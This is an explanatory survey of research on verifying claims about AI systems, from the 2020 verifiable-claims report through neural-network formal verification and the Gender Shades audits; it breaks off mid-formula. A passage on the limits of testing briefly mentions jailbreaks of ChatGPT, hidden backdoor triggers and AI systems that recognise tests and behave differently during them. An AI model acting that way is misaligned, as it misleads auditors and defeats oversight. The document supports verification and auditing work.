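# Research on verifying claims about AI systems: what earlier work tried and what it established

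## What it means to verify a claim about an AI system

Verifying a claim about an AI system means checking what a developer says about it without simply taking the developer's word. The claim may concern how the system behaves, how the developer built it, which version is running, or what the developer has not done. The person checking may be a customer, an auditor, a regulator or a foreign government. The methods come from computer security, cryptography, chip design, financial auditing and arms control.

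On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An early copy had 1,171 names, and by 2 August Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, the signers asked for a working means of slowing development but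 did not ask anyone to use it. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, therefore overstated the request by telling CNN's readers that the signers wanted the government to slow AI development. The signers also disagreed about what the tools should be, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form they should take.

The word "verification" does not appear in the statement. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, made the connection in a post titled *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It argued that if rivals are to agree on a pace, each needs a way to check on the others without relying on naive trust. Amodo dates the field's start to a month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, which puts it in April 2020, when researchers from companies, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI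 Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). Some of the methods are much older, and Amodo calls the expertise involved "long-standing".

### Four kinds of claim

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train the model, a computer runs example data through it, measures how far the output is from what it should be, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the developer stops the process. Inference is the later use of the model, for example to answer customers' questions, and the weights stay fixed while it runs. Both training and inference run on AI chips, specialised data-centre processors that do a great many multiplications and additions in parallel. The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

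Now suppose a developer makes the following statement. It trained its model with under 10^25 FLOP, on licensed data. The model refuses requests for help with making chemical weapons. And this is the model now answering customers. (For scale: a chip that does 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand such chips would need twelve days, if they never idled.)

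The claim that the model refuses is about its behaviour, so anyone who can send the model questions can test the claim. A single set of usable instructions refutes it. Confirming it is harder, because even after a thousand refusals the model might comply with a request phrased differently.

The claims about the FLOP figure and the licences concern training, which has finished by the time anyone checks them. Querying the finished model reveals little about either, so the evidence has to come from records or from the computers that ran the training.

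Verifying a model's identity means checking that the model that was tested is the one answering customers. A developer could test one model and then serve a cheaper or altered one under the same name. Brundage and colleagues raise this concern about cloud providers, which might save money by running a less powerful model than they advertise.

The statement also contains easily missed claims about what the developer did not do. Saying that training took under 10^25 FLOP implies that no further training brought the total to that level. The developer could hand over an accurate record of a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP but omit a second run that continued from the same weights and made the claim false. Similarly, a complete set of licences for the declared data does not show whether the developer also used undeclared data. To rule out such omissions, a verifier needs some limit on everything the developer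 could have done, and then an account of how the developer used all of that capacity.

Amodo offers three examples of claims worth checking between the United States and China, and they fall into the same categories. The first, that certain chips do only inference and no training, is a claim about something not done. The second, that the model in service is the one that passed certain tests, is a claim about identity. The third, that training follows agreed code and data, is a claim about training. Only the second involves the model's behaviour, because it refers to tests the model passed.

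### Provers, verifiers and what the verifier still has to trust

The prover, usually a developer or the operator of a data centre, makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and the verifier checks it. The prover normally has secrets to keep, above all the model's weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. Handing over everything would settle many disputes, but few provers would agree to it. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board makes protecting such secrets part of its definition: verification should let parties attest to claims about an AI system without compromising the system's security or proprietary information.

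Two old cryptographic tools help here. The simpler one is the hash commitment. A hash function turns any file, however large, into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and for the functions in current use nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. So the developer publishes the hash of its weights on the day auditors test the model. A year later it hands the auditors a file, they hash it, and a match tells them that this is the file from the day of the test. Meanwhile the published string has told competitors nothing useful about the weights. (If the data are short or guessable, an outsider could hash every candidate and look for a match, so the prover mixes in a secret random number first.)

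The other tool is the digital signature. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes a check against the public key, and each signature is valid for only one message. A signed statement of the FLOP figure therefore shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since.

Signatures and commitments do not guarantee that a statement is true. A developer can sign a wrong FLOP figure or commit to an invented training log. But a commitment prevents the developer from rewriting the log after it learns what the verifier will ask.

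A trust assumption is anything the verifier must believe, without checking it, for the evidence to support the claim. To write these assumptions down, Brundage and colleagues borrow the "assurance case" from safety engineering, where the builders of nuclear plants and aircraft present one to regulators. A common format called Claims, Arguments and Evidence breaks a top-level claim into subclaims and links each to its evidence with an explicit argument. Any claim the writer asserts without justification counts as an assumption.

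For the refusal claim, the evidence might be 5,000 prompts about chemical weapons, all refused. The argument is that these prompts resemble what a real attacker would try. The assumptions are that the service did not recognise the testers and treat them differently, and that the developer has not changed the model since. A hash commitment helps with the second assumption only if something links the committed file to the service that customers use. Remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded, could provide that link. The verifier then has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip. Much of the research on verification replaces one assumption with another in this way, and whether the new assumption is better depends on the verifier. For example, a customer may trust an American chip company that a Chinese ministry would not.

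### *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*

The 2020 paper began as a project about trust in general. In April 2019, 35 people from universities, companies and civil society met at a workshop in San Francisco. During the writing, the organisers narrowed the subject from trust to claims that someone can check, after outside reviewers urged them to avoid overreach. The paper appeared a year after the workshop with 59 listed authors. Brundage and colleagues say that reviewers commented on portions of it, that the whole never went through formal peer review, and that being listed as an author does not mean agreeing with every part.

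"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. The paper distinguishes this from formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof of a technical claim under certain assumptions. Verification in the looser sense comes in degrees, and most of the claims the paper discusses will never be certain. The definition still excludes many statements. For example, the paper lists a developer's promise to act in line with society's interests, and it is hard to imagine a test that such a promise would fail. The claim that a system "refuses requests for help with making chemical weapons" is much easier to test, though someone still has to decide what counts as help.

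Brundage and colleagues started from distrust of ethics principles. By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published some, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing", since the principles bound nobody and outsiders could not tell whether a company followed them. Brundage and colleagues draw a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind a plane's safety rather than on the manufacturer's publicity. Users of AI systems also need a way to judge claims. Someone who wants to run sensitive documents through a translation system has to decide whether to believe its privacy claims, and without evidence people tend towards blind trust or blind rejection.

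Their remaining motive is the one that the signers of the 2026 letter shared. A developer who suspects that competitors are cutting corners on safety has a reason to cut them too. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. If each can see what the other is doing, a company can offer to hold back for as long as its rival does. Somebody still has to respond to a breach, however, and between states no higher authority will. Companies also face a legal problem, which Brundage and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Cooperation among competitors can violate antitrust law, and American courts have consistently rejected the defence that a restraint on competition served safety.

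"Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" groups mechanisms into three types. Institutional mechanisms shape people's incentives and make their conduct more visible. Software mechanisms provide evidence about a particular system, and hardware mechanisms concern the physical machines. Each of the report's ten recommendations addresses a specific obstacle.

| Mechanism | Obstacle in 2020 | Recommendation |
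|---|---|---|
| *Institutional* | | |
| Third-party auditing | Outsiders cannot see into AI development | A coalition should create a task force on how to conduct and fund audits |
| Red teaming (staged attacks that look for flaws) | Developers miss risks they did not think of | Developers should run exercises and share their methods |
| Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders have little incentive, and no formal route, to report faults | Developers should pilot payments for such reports |
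| Incident sharing | A company that discloses its failures bears the cost alone | Developers should share more, including through joint channels |
| *Software* | | |
| Audit trails | AI systems lack traceable logs of design, development and operation | Standards bodies should work out requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Interpretability (study of a model's inner workings) | Models give predictions without explanations | Developers and funders should support research that serves audits |
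| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Standards are missing and few developers have the skills | Developers should build and share tools with common performance measures |
| *Hardware* | | |
| Secure hardware | Protected areas for code and data exist on ordinary processors, not on specialised AI chips | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips, or agree on best practice |
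| Precise compute measurement | No standard exists for counting computation | One or more labs should account for a single project in great detail |
| Computing power for academics | Academics lack the machines to test industry's claims | Governments should fund much more of it |

Most of this is groundwork, since a task force, a pilot and a trial estimate would not have let anyone check the imaginary developer's statement in 2020. Red teams and bounties can test the refusal claim by finding failures, but they cannot show that none remain. Remote attestation could be used to check identity, but it ran on processors that did not suit the largest models. The call for outside auditors has since had some official response. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House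 in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month.

The recommendation on compute measurement may be the most important of the ten for claims that a developer did not do something. Brundage and colleagues observe that an auditor might notice that an organisation has more computing power than it reported using on a project, and so uncover activity that it left out. For example, a hypothetical developer with ten thousand chips, each running at 10^15 operations per second, can do about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in thirty days. If it declares 0.9 × 10^25 for training and 1.2 × 10^25 for serving customers, roughly 0.5 × 10^25 is unaccounted for, enough to carry the true training total well past the limit. The auditor cannot tell from the totals whether that capacity was used or the chips stood idle, but does know how large the gap is.

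A claim that a training run used under 10^25 FLOP needs a rule for counting operations before it is properly falsifiable. Developers often mix number formats within one run, and an 8-bit operation makes different demands on the hardware from a 64-bit one, so two honest developers could arrive at different FLOP counts for the same work.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that verification has limits. They write that narrow properties are easier to verify than broad ones, but the broad ones tend to matter more to society. Claims that could be checked may go unchecked because customers choose products for convenience. When a check exposes a false claim, the people it harms may lack the power to get it corrected. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues also want regulation.

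### When the field began

Amodo's date of April 2020 is partly right, but it is far too late as a date for the methods. The 2020 paper gave people from separate specialisms a common problem and a common set of headings, which have lasted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which cites the paper, lists human-led audits, software mechanisms and hardware mechanisms as routes to verification, and adds protection for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues never claimed that the methods were new. They describe some of their mechanisms as existing ones that need extending, and note that methods for assuring the security of computing hardware long precede the growth of AI. Their models for audits and logs come from finance and aircraft flight recorders.

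Part of the disagreement is about the word "verification". In the talk *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Robert Trager, who works on international AI governance, notes that computer science already has a field called verification, which deals with interrogating a system you control. Customers, regulators and foreign governments face a different problem, because someone else controls the system. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying with an agreement. If the field means research on that problem for AI, a start around 2020 is defensible, and the field is still small. A post on the forum LessWrong, *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls it "still tiny" and short of talent and money. Computer scientists were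 already working on verifying neural networks a decade earlier. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella on how to do it.

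## Mathematical proofs about what a network will do

Formal verification is the strictest way to check a claim about a system's behaviour, because it proves that the system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. People could partly do this for the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s by going through a list. These systems stored their knowledge as if-then rules, which programmers wrote with a specialist's help. ONCOCIN, for example, advised doctors at a Stanford cancer clinic on patients in trials of experimental treatments. One of its rules set a drug dose at 75 per cent of the previous one when treatment resumed after an aborted cycle and the blood counts did not call for a lower dose.

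*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described a program that looked for mistakes in an expert system's rules. For each decision, the program listed every combination of the relevant conditions and worked out which rules applied to each. Two rules conflicted if they gave different answers for the same combination, and were redundant if they gave the same answer. If no rule applied to a combination, a rule was probably missing.

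In one worked example, the dose of a drug depended on three conditions with two possible values each, which makes eight combinations. Two combinations had no rule, and one had a duplicate rule. Two rules conflicted in a combination for patients whose blood counts called for a lower dose. One rule chose the smaller of 250 mg per square metre and the previous dose, while the other first reduced the previous dose to allow for the blood counts. The patient's dose would have depended on which rule ONCOCIN tried first.

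Suwa and colleagues wanted a systematic check because even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a set of rules is free of errors. They still left the final judgment to a specialist, because a combination that no rule covers may make no medical sense. Their program also could not tell whether 250 mg was a good dose. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program, CHECK, that also looked for circular rules and for clauses the system could never reach. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) reported in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* that CHECK's developers had run it on a wide variety of systems.

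Training a neural network produces weights rather than such rules, and a single weight usually has no meaning that a specialist could confirm or correct. The inputs are often continuous quantities such as speeds and angles, so a finite table can't list every combination either.

The developers of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, began with a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes and worried that certified aircraft hardware lacked the memory for it. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that no number of simulations can rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

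### Turning a property into a search

A network consists of layers of nodes. Each node adds up the values from the layer before, multiplied by weights, and applies an activation function to the total. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella published a method for networks with a smooth activation function. They replaced the function's curve with straight pieces and gave the result to a general-purpose logic solver. If the solver found a counterexample that the real network did not reproduce, they made the approximation finer. According to Katz and colleagues, the method could handle only networks with at most 20 hidden nodes (nodes between the input and the output).

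Reluplex works on networks with a simpler activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, where ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A node is "on" if its total is positive, and it passes that total on unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Once you fix which nodes are on, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods solve linear problems quickly. But n nodes have 2^n on/off patterns, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 nodes.

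To prove a property, you have a solver search for an input that breaks it. For example, the claim might be that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead. The solver looks for speeds and angles within the stated ranges at which the network ranks "clear of conflict" as the best option. Anyone can confirm a failure it finds by running the network once on that input. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, the claim holds for the entire range.

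One example small enough to work through by hand is the claim that f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) never exceeds 1.5 for x between 0 and 2.

The cheapest approach is interval arithmetic, which keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each part. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference must therefore lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This is correct but useless here, because 2 is more than 1.5. (To reach 2, x would have to be 2 in one term and at most 1 in the other.)

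Now split the range at x = 1, where the ReLU on the right switches on:

- For x from 0 to 1 that ReLU is off, so f(x) = x, which runs from 0 to 1.
- For x from 1 to 2 both are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range is 0 to 1, which proves the claim. The proof needs the algebra as well as the splitting, because interval arithmetic on the piece from 1 to 2 still gives a range of 0 to 2. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both contain the same x.

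Probably no algorithm can always avoid going through the cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast. Their proof turns a well-known member of the family, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of clauses with three true-or-false terms each, and the task is to make at least one term true in every clause. If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 when at least one of the terms a, b and c is true, and 0 when none is. The network computes this expression for each clause and adds up the results. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the sum can reach the number of clauses, so a method that quickly answered every such question about networks would also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

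That result is about the worst case, and real networks can be easier. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It gives each node one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after, and temporarily allows pairs of values that don't fit the ReLU function. It repairs these pairs one at a time, and splits a node into its on and off cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. It also narrows the range of each variable as it runs, which often shows that a node can only be on, or only off. In the experiments, splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others.

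### The aircraft networks

Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLU nodes in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The lowest score marks the best option.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, and none took it longer than 93 seconds. The best of the others answered three. The team then tested ten more realistic properties, including these:

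| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the output is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
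| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the output is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the output is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last output was "weak left", the output is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The last of these failures was a real fault. The network gave different advice from the lookup table on one input, and retraining was meant to correct this. The 35 failures in the second row came from the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. On reflection this behaviour was acceptable, so the property itself was wrong.

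Reluplex computed its proofs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors are not a guarantee. The proofs also cover only the network's advice, not whether an aircraft that follows it avoids a collision. That depends on how aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left to future work.

### Bounds that a graphics chip can compute

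The most successful tools today still use splitting, but they replace the exact solver with a method that needs much less computation. The leading one is α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the team's description of it. The tool encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries those lines through the network, which retains some of the information that interval arithmetic discards.

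In the small example, x is between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x) is just x. The other term, ReLU(x − 1), is never above the line x/2 and never below the line α(x − 1), for any slope α between 0 and 1. Since f subtracts this term, f is at least x − x/2, which is never below 0, and at most x − α(x − 1). With α = 0 the upper limit is x, which can reach 2, no better than before. With α = 1 the upper limit is exactly 1, which proves the claim without any splitting. A large network has a great many of these slopes, which are the α in the tool's name, and the tool improves them step by step with gradient methods, much as a developer trains a network.

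In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the true ReLUs add up, and the best available limit may still be too loose. The tool then uses branch and bound. It picks a ReLU that could be on or off, treats the two cases separately, and computes new limits for each. It drops a case once the limits prove the property there, and otherwise splits it again. The β part includes the condition "this node is on" or "this node is off" in the calculation of the limits. All of this runs efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs). The worst case is no better, but the tool can check far more cases before time runs out.

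### What the tools could prove by 2026

Researchers have held VNN-COMP, a competition for tools that verify neural networks, every year since 2020. The tools run on rented computers of equal cost. Each tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Eleven took part in July 2026.

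α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That is 94 per cent, though the participants vote on which sets of problems go into the main track, so the figure says little about networks in general. Three tools settled all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. At that rate, the property that had taken Reluplex 110 hours (and had still left four networks open) needs at most 87 minutes for all 45. Better hardware deserves part of the credit.

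The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. If an AI system can write a near-winning tool that quickly, a shortage of programmers is probably not what limits the field.

Size is a more serious obstacle. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it, each of which was that certain changes to some or all of one picture's 150,528 pixel values could not alter its classification. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are much harder to verify. One problem set used two image-classifying transformers that the people who proposed it had deliberately made shallow and narrow, with fewer than 80,000 weights each. In 45 problems about traffic-sign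 classifiers with at most 1.8 million weights, the tools found 36 counterexamples and no proofs.

Some work has gone further with language models by giving up strict proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied a related method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. It checked whether the model's next token (the next word or piece of a word) would stay the same under small numerical disturbances. With a safety margin of 1.5, some of the certificates were wrong. Widening the margin to 2.0 removed every error across 450 test cases but lowered the success rate at one disturbance size from 54 to 40 per cent. Because the margin comes from experiments, the result is good evidence but not proof. Openly released language models now have hundreds of billions of weights, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-2.

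Developers can also train a network to be easier to prove things about, but it then performs less well. One set of 2026 problems came from classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When the permitted change was 8 out of 255 brightness levels, the two classifiers labelled about 57 per cent of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify the answer for about 35 per cent. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90 per cent of the same photographs correctly.

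An outsider also has to worry about mistakes in the tools. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, including faulty or missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. False proofs are particularly hard to notice because, when tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported proof unless a counterexample works. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if nobody finds an input that refutes it. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to have every tool output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

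Such proofs would remove the need to trust the tool, but checking them still requires the network's weights. A developer that won't share its weights can only report that it ran the check itself, unless it also provides a cryptographic proof that it did so.

### Who writes the property?

*Expert System Verification and Validation* quotes a 1987 definition: "verification means building the system right". Whether it is the right system is a separate question, and the 35 aircraft networks with the "wrong" scores show that the two questions can easily have different answers. A proof is only as good as the statement it proves, which researchers call the specification.

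The imaginary developer in the previous section claimed that its model refuses requests for help making chemical weapons. To prove this, someone would have to define mathematically which inputs count as such requests and which outputs count as refusals. One of the VNN-COMP problem sets, safeNLP, shows how far this work has progressed. It takes sentences in which a user asks whether a chatbot is a robot, or asks for medical advice, and generates variants with the same meaning. A language model turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the range to check is the smallest box that contains all the lists. The tool must then prove that a small classifier gives the correct label everywhere in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, and the property held in 418.

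Even in those 418 cases, the proof does not cover paraphrases that fall outside the box. It also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, which is vastly bigger than the classifier and its roughly 4,000 weights. The safeNLP paper suggests using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. That seems sensible, but it is a much weaker claim than the developer's.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, listed writing specifications and modelling a system's environment among the main challenges in verifying AI. Seshia later co-wrote a far more ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee needs a safety specification, which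 describes mathematically what effects are acceptable, and a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Software then proves that, if the world behaves as the model describes, the system meets the specification, or at least that the probability of harm is below some limit.

Their main argument is that testing cannot provide this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Someone who plants a hidden trigger in a model can make it cryptographically hard to find. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, and the world changes after testing ends. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

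The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to write the specification or the world model on which the guarantee depends. A specification that the system must never cause a person harm would need formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither is easy to formalise in general. The world model is arguably harder to write. For the aircraft it would need equations of motion, but for a chatbot it would have to cover what people do after reading the chatbot's answers.

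Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. Theoretical definitions of harm and causation exist, and engineers can sometimes define harm for one use without settling what it means everywhere. If no single specification is adequate, a developer could require the system to satisfy several at once, or a probability distribution over them. The world model does not have to be accurate either, as long as it errs by allowing for more than can really happen. For example, a delivery robot's model could assume that a pedestrian may step in any direction at any moment. If the robot is safe under that assumption, nobody needs to predict what the pedestrian will do.

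The last reply is the strongest, and it works well for robots and aircraft but badly for systems that talk to people. A cautious model of readers would have to include the possibility that almost any useful answer might lead someone to do harm, so the only system anyone could prove safe would be one that says nothing. The comparison with bridges is doubtful for the same reason, since engineers can put a number on the heaviest load a bridge will carry. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that tests also rest on assumptions, above all that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. This is a weakness of tests, but it doesn't show that a usable world model is within reach.

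An outside verifier would also have to trust the world model. If the developer writes it and leaves out a way the system could cause harm, the proof can be valid even though the system is dangerous. A regulator or a foreign government would have to examine each of the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet produced such a model for a general-purpose AI system.

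## Auditing a system by testing its behaviour

When nobody can prove how a system will behave, a verifier can still test it on many inputs and count how often it goes wrong. An audit of this kind compares the results with a stated claim or standard. Social scientists tested people this way well before anyone tested software. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers fictitious job applications with equal education and experience, and randomly choose whether the applicant is named Emily or Lakisha. Random choice tends to spread the differences among employers evenly between the two names, so if the gap in replies is large enough, the name is probably the cause.

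Suppose 500 employers receive an application from Emily and another 500 receive one from Lakisha, and Emily gets 50 replies while Lakisha gets 35. Even if every employer ignored the names, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in eleven. With ten times as many applications and the same proportions, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed auditing internet platforms in a similar way. Their first example was a much older system, SABRE, which American Airlines ran and travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. It often listed American's own flights first even when they were longer and more expensive. In 1984, regulators required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

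Disclosing code helps less with modern software. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what part of it did. Some tested it by feeding it data and looking at the results. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that harmful behaviour may come from the combination of an algorithm and its data, so reading the algorithm may tell an investigator little.

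Sandvig and colleagues considered several ways of testing a platform from outside. Researchers can survey its users, but people misremember what they saw. They can send it automated requests, or create fake accounts that differ only in one trait, such as the user's apparent income. Or they can pay real people to run set searches and save the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought the last option the most promising, partly because an American computer-crime law seemed to threaten researchers who used automated programs but not people paid to do the same thing by hand. Audits of platforms had already begun. Teaching slides from Penn HCI cite a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, which found that Google's adverts were 25 per cent more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

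The early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, and the researchers had little interest in any particular one. An audit of a search engine examines a single company, which has strong reasons to resist. Both kinds of audit work only if the landlord or company doesn't know it is being tested.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an influential audit of commercial AI, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies photographed faces as "male" or "female". The audit began in 2016 as Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT. Her own struggles with face-detection systems inspired it, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

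The three companies made almost no explicit claims for an audit to test. None reported accuracy on existing benchmarks in its documentation, and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. By selling the software, the companies implied that it worked well enough for any faces their customers might use it on.

The next step is to choose a test population. Two existing collections of faces were 80 and 86 per cent lighter-skinned, so a system could do well on them while failing on darker-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had relatively equal numbers of men and women, and the countries gave a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale, which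 the researchers then divided into "lighter" and "darker". The researchers judged gender from names, titles and appearance, and acknowledged that two gender categories do not cover everyone.

In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through each company's public service and compared the error rates by group:

| System | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
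| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The last step is to explain the difference. The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, so image quality might have been the cause. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, because darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. Testing from outside couldn't settle this because the companies did not say what data they had used.

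In December 2017, before publication, the researchers sent all three companies a copy of the paper that did not name them. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had shrunk from 21 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 34 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34 to 17 at IBM.

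Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 per cent, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Being named in public probably pushed the first three companies to act. The comparison suggests this but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had improved.

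It is also unclear what improved. The researchers had not released their photographs, but the original paper contained enough information to rebuild the collection, so a company could have tuned its software to those particular politicians. IBM's own replication put its error rate for darker-skinned women at 3.5 per cent, but counted only answers to which its system assigned at least 99 per cent confidence. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0 per cent. Progress on guessing gender also does not carry over to other uses of face recognition. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of which decide whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

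### What a clean test can show

Microsoft's system made no errors on lighter-skinned men in 2017, but there were only about 385 of them. To see how much this proves, suppose the true failure rate is p and each test is independent of the others. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. At 95 per cent confidence, the auditor rules out any value of p for which a clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The limit is where

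(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

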